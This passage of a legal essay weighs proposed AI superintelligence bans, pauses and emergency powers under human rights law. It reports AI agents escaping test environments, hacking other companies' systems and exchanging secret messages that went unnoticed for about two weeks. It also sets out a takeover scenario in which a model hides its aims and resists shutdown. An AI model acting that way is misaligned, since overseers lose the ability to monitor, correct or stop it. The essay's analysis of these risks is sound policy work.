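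For many results, the state can protect much of this scrutiny by restricting only the dangerous details. An evaluator can report that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, and describe the test in general terms, without printing the instructions the model gave. Qualified researchers elsewhere would need the full results to check them. The bird flu advisers recommended something similar in 2011 and then found that nobody had a practical way to share the missing details. A government that wants this option for AI should set up a system for sharing such details, with rules on access and appeals, before it needs to restrict a paper.

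## Bans on AI models and pauses in development

A ban on a class of AI models affects everyone who builds, owns or uses them, so it affects more people than a ban on a research paper. The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. No human rights court or treaty body has ruled on a ban of this kind, so any prediction of how one would rule relies on analogy.

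### What the bill prohibits

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

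A second ban covers any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, or deploy it, even inside their own organisation. Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these traits, which include the capacity to:

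- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify the system's own functions.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. In the EU, a developer that reaches the same threshold must notify the European Commission but may continue working.

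Individuals who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution, loss of their charters and a permanent end to their business. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway.

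### Whether the bill covers today's models

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would outlaw systems for what they might become. The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and today's leading models seem to have several of the listed traits. The sponsors themselves wrote in a press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

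The evidence on the first trait supports Schlangen. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Schlangen points to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that automate research, without the qualifier "greatly". The trait of deceiving humans may be even broader, since almost any chatbot can bluff if a user asks it to play poker.

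A statute can ban existing products and still be clear, so the bill does not fail the legality test for that reason alone. But a developer cannot easily tell which products this bill bans. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems and has spoken warmly of medical breakthroughs, but a prosecutor would apply the text of the statute. If the six traits are only examples, officials could rely on the phrase "could lead to" to add others after a developer had finished its model. A closed list, with a published test for each trait, would remove most of this problem.

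The definition of superintelligence is also vague. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and what qualifies as "most" domains depends on how they are counted. The sponsors' earlier wording was broader still. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that merely match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its description of disempowering humanity included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A government could stretch "undermining" to cover a model that helps people write effective political criticism.

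Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems before they have done harm. This is a weaker objection in human rights law, which lets a state act on good evidence of a future danger. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this even for one of the most severe restrictions it has upheld, Turkey's dissolution of the largest party in its parliament over plans that the Court thought incompatible with democracy. In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), it held that a state need not wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out such plans, provided the danger is sufficiently established and imminent.

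### The sponsors' reasons for acting early

The sponsors believe that AI developers are already losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, made public in July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, agrees with the sponsors, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) he urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

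These incidents are much better evidence than a general fear of AI because they show actual systems breaking restrictions. They support rules on containment, monitoring and internet access particularly well. They are less direct evidence that a more capable model would disempower humanity, and under the *Refah* standard a government would have to explain how incidents like these would lead to that outcome. It could reasonably argue that developers should not make an agent ten times more capable when it already escapes its test environment.

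The sponsors also rely on the companies' own promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay new models in similar circumstances. According to the press release, none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. These promises make it harder for the companies to call every pause unreasonable. But they could also be the basis for a milder law that requires a company to stop when a model fails a specified safety test.

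The bill's own licensing system is another milder option. If charters and prior approval will be enough to protect the public once the department exists, a court would ask why something similar could not work in the meantime. The government's best answer is that it has nobody to run such a system yet. That would justify a pause while it hires people and writes rules, but probably no longer.

### Prison and dissolution

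Criminal penalties give developers a human rights claim that they might otherwise lack. A training run may not count as expression, and the ICCPR does not protect property. But article 9 of the ICCPR forbids arbitrary detention, and the UN Human Rights Committee interprets "arbitrary" to include punishment that is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. An engineer facing prison could therefore demand that the state justify the sentence.

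Recklessness is a better standard than strict liability, which would punish people for models whose abilities nobody could have predicted. An engineer who trained a model with due care and then found that it could automate AI research would probably not have been reckless. But the bill also bans possession, so the same engineer could commit a crime by keeping the model after seeing the test results. A fair law would give people time to report a model and then delete it, secure it or remove the dangerous capability. Sanders and Casar would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests they expect some models to be kept in a safer form.

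The ban on possession raises a similar problem on the day the law takes effect. A hospital might already be running a downloaded model on its own server. Without a transition period, it would be unfair to punish the hospital for continuing to run the model, because it broke no law when it installed it, though the punishment would not strictly be retroactive.

In *Cumpănă and Mazăre v. Romania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that a penalty can violate the ECHR even when the conviction does not. Two journalists had accused local officials of corruption without enough evidence. The Court accepted that Romania could convict them, but not that it could sentence them to seven months in prison and ban them from journalism for a year. A pardon had kept the two men out of prison, but the Court thought such sentences would still discourage other journalists. By the same reasoning,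 a state that might lawfully fine a researcher for releasing a model's weights could still violate the ECHR if it imprisoned the researcher for years.

The sponsors compare their 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for someone who knowingly builds a system to overthrow a government. It is much less convincing for the precursor traits, because someone training a coding model may be unsure whether it will meet the "greatly accelerate" criterion, whereas the maker of a nuclear weapon knows what it is.

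Harsh penalties could also make the public less safe. A developer who risks 20 years in prison if a test finds a forbidden trait has a strong reason not to run the test. An engineer who discovers that a colleague has broken the law may hesitate to report it if doing so could shut down the whole company. A government would need evidence that the extra deterrence outweighs this loss of information.

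Automatic dissolution would be especially open to legal challenge in Europe. In *G.I.E.M. and Others v. Italy* (2018), Italian courts had confiscated land from companies because of unlawful building, although some of the companies had not been parties to the criminal trials. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of both the rule against punishment without law and the right to property. It objected that confiscation was automatic, so judges could not choose a less severe measure or consider how much each owner was to blame. A law that dissolved an AI company with thousands of employees because of one team's reckless experiment would have the same flaw unless a judge could choose a lesser penalty.

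### When a law may refuse exceptions

Most human rights cases concern a decision about one person or publication, but a ban on AI models applies to everyone. A developer that considers its model safe will want an exception. The leading judgment on when a state may refuse one is *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013).

The campaign group Animal Defenders International made a television advertisement about the treatment of primates that showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage and then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared British television advertisements rejected it in 2005 because a statute banned political advertising on television and radio, and the ban covered any advertisement from a group with mainly political aims, whatever its content. The group lost in the British courts and then, by nine votes to eight, at the European Court of Human Rights.

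The Court held that a state may apply a general rule to situations defined in advance, even if the rule produces some hard cases. It mainly examines the legislature's reasons for choosing the rule, and the stronger those reasons are, the less weight it gives to the rule's effect on one applicant.

Parliament had reviewed the ban with unusual care. An expert committee had examined it in 1998, and parliamentary committees and the Electoral Commission had later considered whether a narrower ban would work. The minister had told Parliament that the ban might breach the ECHR, because Switzerland had lost a similar case in 2001. Parliament then passed it with support from all the main parties.

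The government also had good reason to fear abuse if it relaxed the ban. Wealthy interests could have set up campaign groups as fronts, and officials would have had to decide which groups were genuine. The Court thought that deciding case by case could lead to uncertainty, litigation, delay and arbitrary results.

Finally, the ban still allowed the group to reach the public through newspapers, posters and the internet, and its staff could appear on radio and television programmes.

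A large minority of eight judges dissented, and five of them wrote that a careful parliamentary debate does not change the standards the Court must apply. A lack of debate had already counted against the British government in *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), where the Court rejected a ban on voting by convicted prisoners partly because it saw no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed whether a blanket ban was proportionate.

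On this reasoning, a ban on superintelligence itself is a good candidate for a rule without exceptions. Officials can't assess a particular superintelligent system until somebody builds it, and building it may be the dangerous part. An exception for careful developers would depend on predictions by companies that are racing each other. If nobody yet has such a system, the ban's immediate impact would also be modest, since no users would lose anything they relied on.

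The precursor ban is a much weaker candidate for a blanket rule, because the models exist, evaluators can test them one at a time, and two models with the same trait may carry very different risks. For example, a model that can find flaws in software might be available only to the people who defend hospitals' computer systems. If the ban covers most leading models, its impact would be very large, and the government would need equally strong reasons for refusing to assess each model individually.

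A ban would deserve more deference if Congress passed it after months of hearings, with evidence from critics and a serious comparison with licensing, than if Congress rushed it through in the week after an accident. Not every supporter of AI safety thinks the present version of the bill is ready. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

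*Animal Defenders* might not help a government before the UN Human Rights Committee. The Committee leaves states no margin of appreciation for restrictions on expression, and its 2011 general comment rejects "generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems". The Committee had websites and search engines in mind, but a chatbot that answers questions from millions of people serves much the same purpose, so the rule could also cover a ban on operating a whole class of chatbots. It would apply less clearly to a ban on developing a system that nobody can yet use.

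### The British bill

British legislators are considering a ban as well. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that bills in both countries sought to ban superintelligent AI, and linked the bills to fears that powerful systems would escape human control. A British ban would face much closer review under human rights treaties than the other country's.

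| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that matters most | ICCPR | ECHR, including its protection of property |
| Domestic courts | Can strike down a statute under the US Constitution | Can declare a statute incompatible with the ECHR but cannot strike it down |
| International complaint | No individual complaints under the ICCPR; individuals can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a regional body that makes recommendations | Individuals and companies can apply to the European Court of Human Rights |
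| Blanket rules | No margin of appreciation for limits on expression | *Animal Defenders* applies directly |

An American company would probably rely on the US Constitution, because the Senate declared when it approved the ICCPR that the main articles do not take effect in US courts without further legislation. A British company could start with the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets UK courts apply the ECHR, and apply to the European Court of Human Rights if it lost.

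If the British government adopted the ban as its own, the Human Rights Act would also require the minister in charge of the bill either to state that it was compatible with the ECHR or to admit being unable to say so and ask Parliament to proceed anyway. The minister responsible for the law challenged in *Animal Defenders* took the second option. That admission, followed by a thorough debate, may serve a government better than a claim of compatibility with little support.

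### Lawful users of a banned model

A ban also harms people who have never used a model for anything dangerous. The closest precedents are cases in which governments blocked websites by accident or for convenience.

The Turkish court in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) first ordered a block on a single Google Sites page that insulted the country's founder. The telecommunications authority said it had no technical means of blocking that page alone, so the court extended the order to all of Google Sites. The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that this violated Yıldırım's freedom of expression. Turkish law did not authorise such a wide block, nobody had told Google that it was hosting an illegal page, and the Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower measure was possible or how many other people would lose access.

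*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) involved a similar accident. Kharitonov ran a news website about electronic publishing. In 2012 the Russian authorities blocked the IP address it shared with many other sites at the same hosting company, because one of those sites published folk tales about cannabis. The Russian courts checked whether the regulator had followed the rules in blocking the cannabis site, but did not consider the effect on Kharitonov's site. The European Court again found a violation. It held that a blocking order must strictly target the illegal content, and that blocking lawful sites as a side effect is arbitrary. It also found that Kharitonov had no effective remedy.

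A government might order a company to withdraw a chatbot with 50 million users after evaluators discover that it can help amateurs make a pathogen. Almost all of those users would be in a similar position to Kharitonov. The order would treat students, programmers and people who use the chatbot to read letters aloud the same way as someone planning an attack.

The comparison is limited because a web page is separate from its neighbours, while the same model weights can produce both instructions for making a pathogen and help with homework. The company may still be able to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones by filtering questions and answers, closing suspicious accounts or offering the risky functions only to approved customers. If these measures work reliably, withdrawing the whole chatbot resembles blocking all of Google Sites. If determined attackers can get past them, the government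 has a much stronger case because it has no narrower measure left. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic repeated the Turkish mistake in one respect, because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans in time and had to cut off both.

A company cannot filter a downloaded model that runs on somebody else's computer, so a ban may be the only control available. It would work poorly, because the government can't retrieve copies that have spread around the world, and making possession a crime would mainly affect people who obey the law. A ban on possession could still be worthwhile if it kept the model off large commercial servers, where an attacker could run many copies at once, but a narrower ban on hosting would achieve that without imprisoning people for having a copy.

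Users who can switch to a similar chatbot have a weak claim, as Akdeniz did over the blocked music sites, but the precursor ban could remove all similar chatbots at once.

A government can reduce the harm a ban does to lawful users without leaving the danger in place. If the risk is low enough, it could give users a few weeks to save their work and find a replacement. It should tell the company and the public which of the model's abilities led to the ban, estimate how many lawful users will lose access, and let some of them challenge the order. In an emergency, it could withdraw the model first and take the other steps within days.

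### Permanent bans, pauses and narrower bans

A ban on something nobody has built may be harder to challenge than a less severe measure, because it may have no obvious victim. The predictions below apply to cases where a developer has standing and the government has plausible but disputed evidence.

| Measure | What stays lawful | Main weakness | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Building and using weaker models | Vague definition; the evidence may change | Fails as drafted; could pass with a testable definition and regular review |
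| Six-month pause on very large training runs | Using existing models; research on smaller ones | Stops harmless models too | Could pass |
| Ban on releasing a model that fails a safety test | Building and studying it privately | No protection from dangers that arise before release | Probably passes for weapons; a poor fit for loss of control |
| Ban on one dangerous capability | Everything else the model does | Depends on reliable tests | Most likely to pass |

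Casar has since suggested a measure closer to the last row. Reason reports that he supports a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would not affect most products and would target a process inside a laboratory, which has a weaker claim to protection as expression than publishing does. But the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Engineers at the leading companies already use AI for much of their work, so a sensible definition might depend on whether a person reviews and approves each change to the next model.

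The length of a ban affects both its severity and how often the government has to justify it. In *Cumhuriyet Vakfı and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court objected to a Turkish court's order that barred a newspaper from republishing a remark the paper had attributed to a presidential candidate. The order was meant to be temporary, but it had no end date and lasted more than ten months without the courts properly explaining why. A restriction can also begin lawfully and become unlawful, as the injunctions against *Spycatcher* did once the book was on sale abroad.

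In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The bill's pause instead ends when the new department has enough staff and has written its rules. Developers cannot bring that about. A president who opposed the department could refuse to appoint anyone, or a later Congress could refuse to fund it. The pause would then continue because of a political dispute, even if the danger had passed.

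Sanders took a similar approach in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a March bill that would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed further legislation. A draft by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes a demand by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". This at least ties the end of the ban to the reason for it. But scientists may never reach a consensus, and public support is a strange condition for restoring a right, since rights are supposed to protect people whom the majority dislikes.

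If a pause has a fixed length, such as six months, it may end before anyone has learned how to control the models, leaving the danger as great as before. It would probably be best for the pause to end on a set date unless the legislature renews it after an independent body has published its findings. The government would then have to show again that the pause was necessary, and a court would have recent evidence to examine.

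### Amendments that would strengthen a ban

The permanent ban would benefit most from regular review. Congress can repeal a law at any time but has no duty to reconsider it, and a developer who thinks the evidence has changed may have to break the law to get a court to consider that evidence. A compulsory review, for example every two years, would give developers another way to present it. Review would also make the ban count as less severe under Alexy's weight formula, so the government could defend it with less certain evidence.

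An exemption for safety research would affect the necessity test. Researchers cannot find out whether a class of models is controllable without studying such models, so a ban with no exemption could prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. *Animal Defenders* shows why a government might still refuse an exemption. Every large AI company says that it does safety research, and a company could build a banned model and call it an experiment. Legislators could avoid the need to judge motives by setting conditions on the work, such as a licensed site without an internet connection, a limit on computing power, outside inspectors and no commercial use. A government would still have a good reason to refuse the exemption if a model were dangerous enough to escape from such a site.

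A right of appeal matters most if an official decides which models the ban covers. The department could test a model, publish a decision that it has a forbidden trait and give the developer a short time to appeal to a court with independent technical advisers. The model could stay offline during the appeal. The crime would then be ignoring the decision, which is much easier to understand than a crime of misjudging what a model "could lead to". Without this step, a developer might first be able to contest the definition at a criminal trial.

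Graded penalties would help the government at the final balancing stage of the proportionality test. An honest mistake could lead to an order to stop, and carelessness to a fine based on the company's revenue. Only people who knowingly defied an order or hid a training run would face prison, with the longest sentences for those who intended a catastrophe. A judge could dissolve a company that kept breaking the law after lesser penalties. Developers would also have less reason to avoid testing their models, particularly if the law protected anyone who promptly reported a dangerous result.

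## Emergency powers and suspended rights

A government that expected its AI ban to fail the ordinary tests might try to suspend the rights the ban restricts. Article 4 of the ICCPR and article 15 of the ECHR allow such suspensions, called derogations, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. No court or treaty body has ruled on a derogation over AI, and the closest precedents concern terrorism, a military coup and a pandemic.

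### The conditions for derogating

The two articles are similar because the drafters of the ECHR worked from an early draft of the ICCPR. The main guides to their meaning are the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29* (2001) and the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). The Court's staff wrote the latter, and it does not bind the judges.

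| Condition | ICCPR, article 4 | ECHR, article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public emergency threatening the life of the nation | The same, or war |
| Proclamation | Official proclamation | Not in the text, but the derogation must be public |
| Notification | Immediately, to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General | To the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, without avoidable delay |
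| Extent | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same |
| Duration | No fixed limit, but measures must be temporary | No fixed limit, and an emergency may last for years |
| Rights no state may suspend | Life; freedom from torture and slavery; no retroactive criminal law; no prison for contractual debt; recognition as a person before the law; thought, conscience and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture and slavery; no retroactive criminal law |

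A state that neglects the formalities can lose the benefit of derogating. The Council of Europe expects the notice of derogation to name the rights and territory it covers. Neither treaty sets a deadline in days. The European Court accepted a notice that Ireland sent twelve days after its measures took effect, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints for the Court until 1998, thought three months too long in a case against Britain. Under Siracusa principle 43, national law should also set the procedure for proclaiming an emergency in advance. A country that wants to be able to derogate in an AI emergency should therefore check whether its emergency laws, which may have been written for wars and floods, cover a cyberattack.

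Even after a valid proclamation, principle 52 requires the authorities to assess each measure separately. Under principle 53, a measure is not strictly required if the "ordinary measures permissible under the specific limitations clauses" would be adequate. The European Court likewise first asks whether the ordinary article allows the measure, and considers the derogation only if it does not.

The rights that no state may suspend would limit what governments could do in an AI emergency. Officials could not torture an engineer, even if they believed the engineer knew how to shut down a runaway system. A legislature could not respond to a disaster by criminalizing AI training that was legal when it took place, because the rule against retroactive punishment also applies in emergencies. General Comment 29 adds protections that article 4 does not list. Even in an emergency, only a court may convict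 someone of a crime, detainees must be able to ask a court to rule on their detention without delay, and people whose rights the state violates must have an effective remedy.

### *Lawless* and the Greek case

The European Court of Human Rights considered emergency powers in the first case it decided, *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless from July to December 1957 without bringing him before a judge, because it suspected him of involvement with the Irish Republican Army. The Court found that Ireland's derogation permitted the detention, which the ECHR's article on liberty otherwise would not have allowed. It defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community".

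The Irish government could point to a secret army on its territory, cross-border attacks that damaged relations with Britain, and a steady rise in violence since the previous autumn, including a fatal ambush days before a tense anniversary. The Court did not require a breakdown of public institutions, which were still working more or less normally. It accepted that the ordinary courts could not cope, because witnesses were afraid and the groups did most of their fighting outside the country. Safeguards also helped the government's case. Parliament could cancel the proclamation at any time, a commission that included two judges could order a detainee's release, and the government had promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law. Lawless gave that undertaking in December and was released.

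Greece lost its case. Army officers had seized power there in April 1967 and suspended much of the constitution, claiming that they had to stop a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained. In the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case* (1969), a sub-commission drew four criteria from *Lawless*:

1. The emergency must be actual or imminent.
2. Its effects must involve the whole nation.
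3. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It must be exceptional, in that the ordinary restrictions the ECHR allows are plainly inadequate.

The word "imminent" appears in the French text of *Lawless* but not in the English. The sub-commission relied on the French text because it was the authentic version. Later cases have relaxed the second criterion, so a crisis confined to one region, such as Northern Ireland, can qualify.

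The officers' argument rested on a forecast that the elections due in May would produce a coalition dominated by communists, that street violence would grow beyond the control of the police, and that conscript soldiers would refuse to fire on crowds. The sub-commission replied that such a coalition was not certain "or even likely". The police had recently cleared occupied university buildings in a few minutes. Of 23 recent strikes on the government's own list, eight had lasted four hours or less and only two had lasted more than two days. The government had access to every secret file but had found very little evidence, and the sub-commission held this against it. The Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1* (1970) records that its Committee of Ministers agreed that Greece had violated the ECHR.

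Many predictions of an AI catastrophe also depend on several steps, in which a company builds a model that can improve itself, and the model acquires aims nobody intended, hides them, and gains enough power to resist being shut down. Under the reasoning in the Greek case, a government would have to produce evidence for each step. If it had inspected the leading laboratories and could still offer only general arguments, a court could fairly count the lack of specific evidence against it.

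### How close the danger must be

The Siracusa Principles are even stricter about speculation. Principle 39, in the UN Economic and Social Council text, requires "actual or imminent danger". Principle 54 bars states from imposing a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A government that fears AI but cannot identify a specific threat has only such an apprehension.

The best authority for such a government is the European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty so it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might face torture in their own countries. Eleven of them complained, arguing that no attack was imminent, that the supposed emergency had no end in sight, and that no other European state had derogated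 over al-Qaeda.

The Court rejected all three arguments. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain at the time of the derogation, but the Court accepted that an atrocity could come without warning, and held that imminence does not "require a State to wait for disaster to strike". It had never required an emergency to be temporary, and the one in Northern Ireland had lasted for years. The Court left each government to assess the danger to its own people. It also took a broader view of what threatens the life of the nation than one British judge, Lord Hoffmann, who had thought that terrorists could kill many people without posing such a threat, because the country's institutions would survive.

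The United Kingdom still lost to nine of the applicants because the detention scheme applied only to foreigners. An official review had reported that almost 30% of the past year's suspects under the main terrorism law were British. The Court held that a scheme which left equally dangerous citizens free was disproportionate and discriminatory. An emergency order that cut off foreign users' access to an AI model, as the US directive of June 2026 did, would have the same weakness if citizens could misuse the model just as easily.

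*A. and Others* gives governments more latitude than principle 54, but its facts limit how far it applies to AI. Al-Qaeda had just killed almost 3,000 people and wanted to kill more. British courts had seen evidence of planned attacks, some of it secret. The main uncertainty was when and where an attack would come, whereas experts disagree about whether loss of control over AI will happen at all. Even for terrorism, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had wanted more than "general appeals to an increased risk".

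### Three AI emergencies

The table applies the criteria from the Greek case to three situations. In the first, prominent researchers warn that AI could soon kill everyone, but nobody has identified a system that is about to do so. In the second, AI agents escape a test environment and break into other companies' computers before engineers shut them down. In the third, an AI-driven attack is disabling hospitals, electricity and payments across a country.

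| Criterion | Warnings alone | Contained escape | Attack under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual or imminent | No | It was real, but it is over | Yes |
| Whole nation affected | Only in the forecast | No | Yes, or a whole region |
| Organised life threatened | Only in the forecast | No | Yes, if services fail for days |
| Ordinary restrictions plainly inadequate | No | No | For a few measures |

A state cannot derogate on the basis of warnings alone. Some researchers would object that an AI system capable of taking over would hide its intentions, so a state that waited for an imminent danger would act too late. This objection is serious, but it supports early ordinary restrictions, which do not require an imminent danger, more than it supports emergency powers. Derogation would mainly add powers such as detention without trial, which do little to prevent a laboratory accident. Derogation could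 become available if intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group had stolen a particular model and was preparing to use it, because that situation would be much closer to *A. and Others*.

A contained escape probably does not qualify either. The escape of OpenAI's agents onto the internet was alarming, but it did not threaten the organised life of any country. The UN Human Rights Committee warns in General Comment 29 that not every catastrophe qualifies, and it considers ordinary limits on rights such as movement and assembly generally enough for major industrial accidents. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court rejected a derogation over post-election protests in Yerevan, despite their scale and the violence, because the government had not shown that they threatened the life of the nation.

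If an AI model escaped, the state could use ordinary law to order the company to disconnect its systems, preserve its records and stop similar experiments during the investigation. The state would have a case for derogating from its human rights obligations only if these measures failed to contain the model, for example if copies were still spreading and attacking other systems.

An attack that was shutting down essential services would very probably justify a derogation, but an hour's failure at one bank would not. Principle 39 covers threats to people's physical integrity and to the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights. Hospitals losing power would threaten at least people's physical integrity.

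Even then, ordinary restrictions would be enough for most of what the government needed to do. It could seize servers, block traffic and make a company switch off a model, all for aims that the ordinary clauses already permit. It could also compel engineers to help repair the damage, because both treaties exclude service during a calamity from their definition of forced labour.

Derogation would make the most difference to detention. The ECHR lists the permitted grounds for detaining people, and the Court refused in *A. and Others* to add to them by balancing liberty against security. If the police wanted to hold suspected attackers for longer than usual before taking them to a judge, they might need a derogation. In *Brannigan and McBride v. United Kingdom* (1993), the Court accepted detention for up to seven days for terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland, where detainees could see a lawyer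 after 48 hours and ask a court to review their detention. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), it rejected detention for at least fourteen days without those protections. The attack might end within a week, and the case for exceptional detention would end soon afterwards.

### What states did during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much clearer emergency than anything AI has yet caused, and most European governments still did not derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The International Law Association (2020) counted 36 derogations across all human rights treaties by 5 May 2020 and called the number unprecedented. But only ten of the 47 states then party to the ECHR derogated from it over the pandemic, most in eastern Europe. Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom confined people to their homes under the limitations on rights that the ECHR ordinarily permits.

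Alan Greene argued on the blog Strasbourg Observers in April 2020 that states should derogate under article 15, and that lawyers tend to overlook how emergency powers can protect a legal order. One reason to agree is that a derogation keeps exceptional measures separate from ordinary law, whereas if judges approve a national lockdown under the ordinary test, later governments can cite the ruling in normal times. Notification also alerts other states and international bodies to the measures. Some scholars go further and argue that the treaties oblige a state to derogate when its measures in effect suspend a right, although the International Law Association notes that the literal wording makes derogation optional.

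The opposing argument is that the ordinary clauses were written for problems like this one, since they already name public health as a reason for restricting many rights. The UN Human Rights Committee took this position in an April 2020 statement, telling states not to derogate if ordinary restrictions could achieve their aims. A government that announces the suspension of rights may also feel freer to abuse its powers. The notification system is least likely to catch the worst offenders, because governments that repress people under ordinary laws have little reason to invite supervision.

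The Court has not settled the dispute. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a man complained that a lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. Romania had derogated, but only from freedom of movement. The Court did not need to examine the derogation because it found that the lockdown was not a deprivation of liberty. In 2022, a chamber of the Court applied the ordinary test to Switzerland's ban on public gatherings and found a violation, noting that Switzerland had not derogated. The Grand Chamber dismissed the case the next year because the trade union group that brought it had not first used the available Swiss remedies.

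For AI, the case for using ordinary limitations rather than derogating is stronger, because most of the proposed controls would last for years and fit existing limitation clauses. Derogation becomes persuasive if a government wants something close to a digital lockdown, such as searching every private computer in the country for copies of a dangerous model. A court that stretched the ordinary privacy test to allow this would set a bad precedent. A derogation would at least force the government to tell other states what it was doing and when it had stopped.

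Governments can also use emergency powers against people who have nothing to do with the emergency. *Article 15* (2026), an online summary of recent cases by the European Court of Human Rights, includes *Domenjoud v. France* (2024). France had used emergency legislation, in force after terrorist attacks, to impose home curfews on people it suspected of planning violence at protests around an international climate summit. A government with emergency powers over AI might use them against people protesting outside a data centre.

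### Why a permanent ban needs an ordinary law

A state cannot use derogation to justify a permanent rule such as the main prohibition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Article 4 treats the emergency as a departure from normal life, and General Comment 29 makes a return to normality the "predominant objective" of any state that derogates. Siracusa principle 48 requires the state to end the derogation as soon as it can. Principle 50 then requires it to restore all rights in full and compensate people who suffered injustice.

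Under *A. and Others*, an emergency can last for years, and a supporter of the ban could argue that superintelligence will remain dangerous for as long as somebody might build it. But the Court expects the state to keep reviewing whether emergency measures are needed, and it applies a stricter test as the danger declines. In *A. and Others*, it was also reassured that Parliament reviewed the powers every year. A state that makes a ban permanent from the first day assumes the result of every future review. And if the danger is only that someone might one day build superintelligence, it is hardly an exceptional crisis, because that possibility is a lasting feature of the modern world.

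The government could use a derogation for a few weeks during an attack while the legislature debated a lasting rule. The new law would have to pass the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality without relying on the emergency, and a review date would strengthen its case. Otherwise the country could end up with what the International Law Association calls an "institutionalized" emergency, in which a government formally ends the emergency but moves its special powers into ordinary law.

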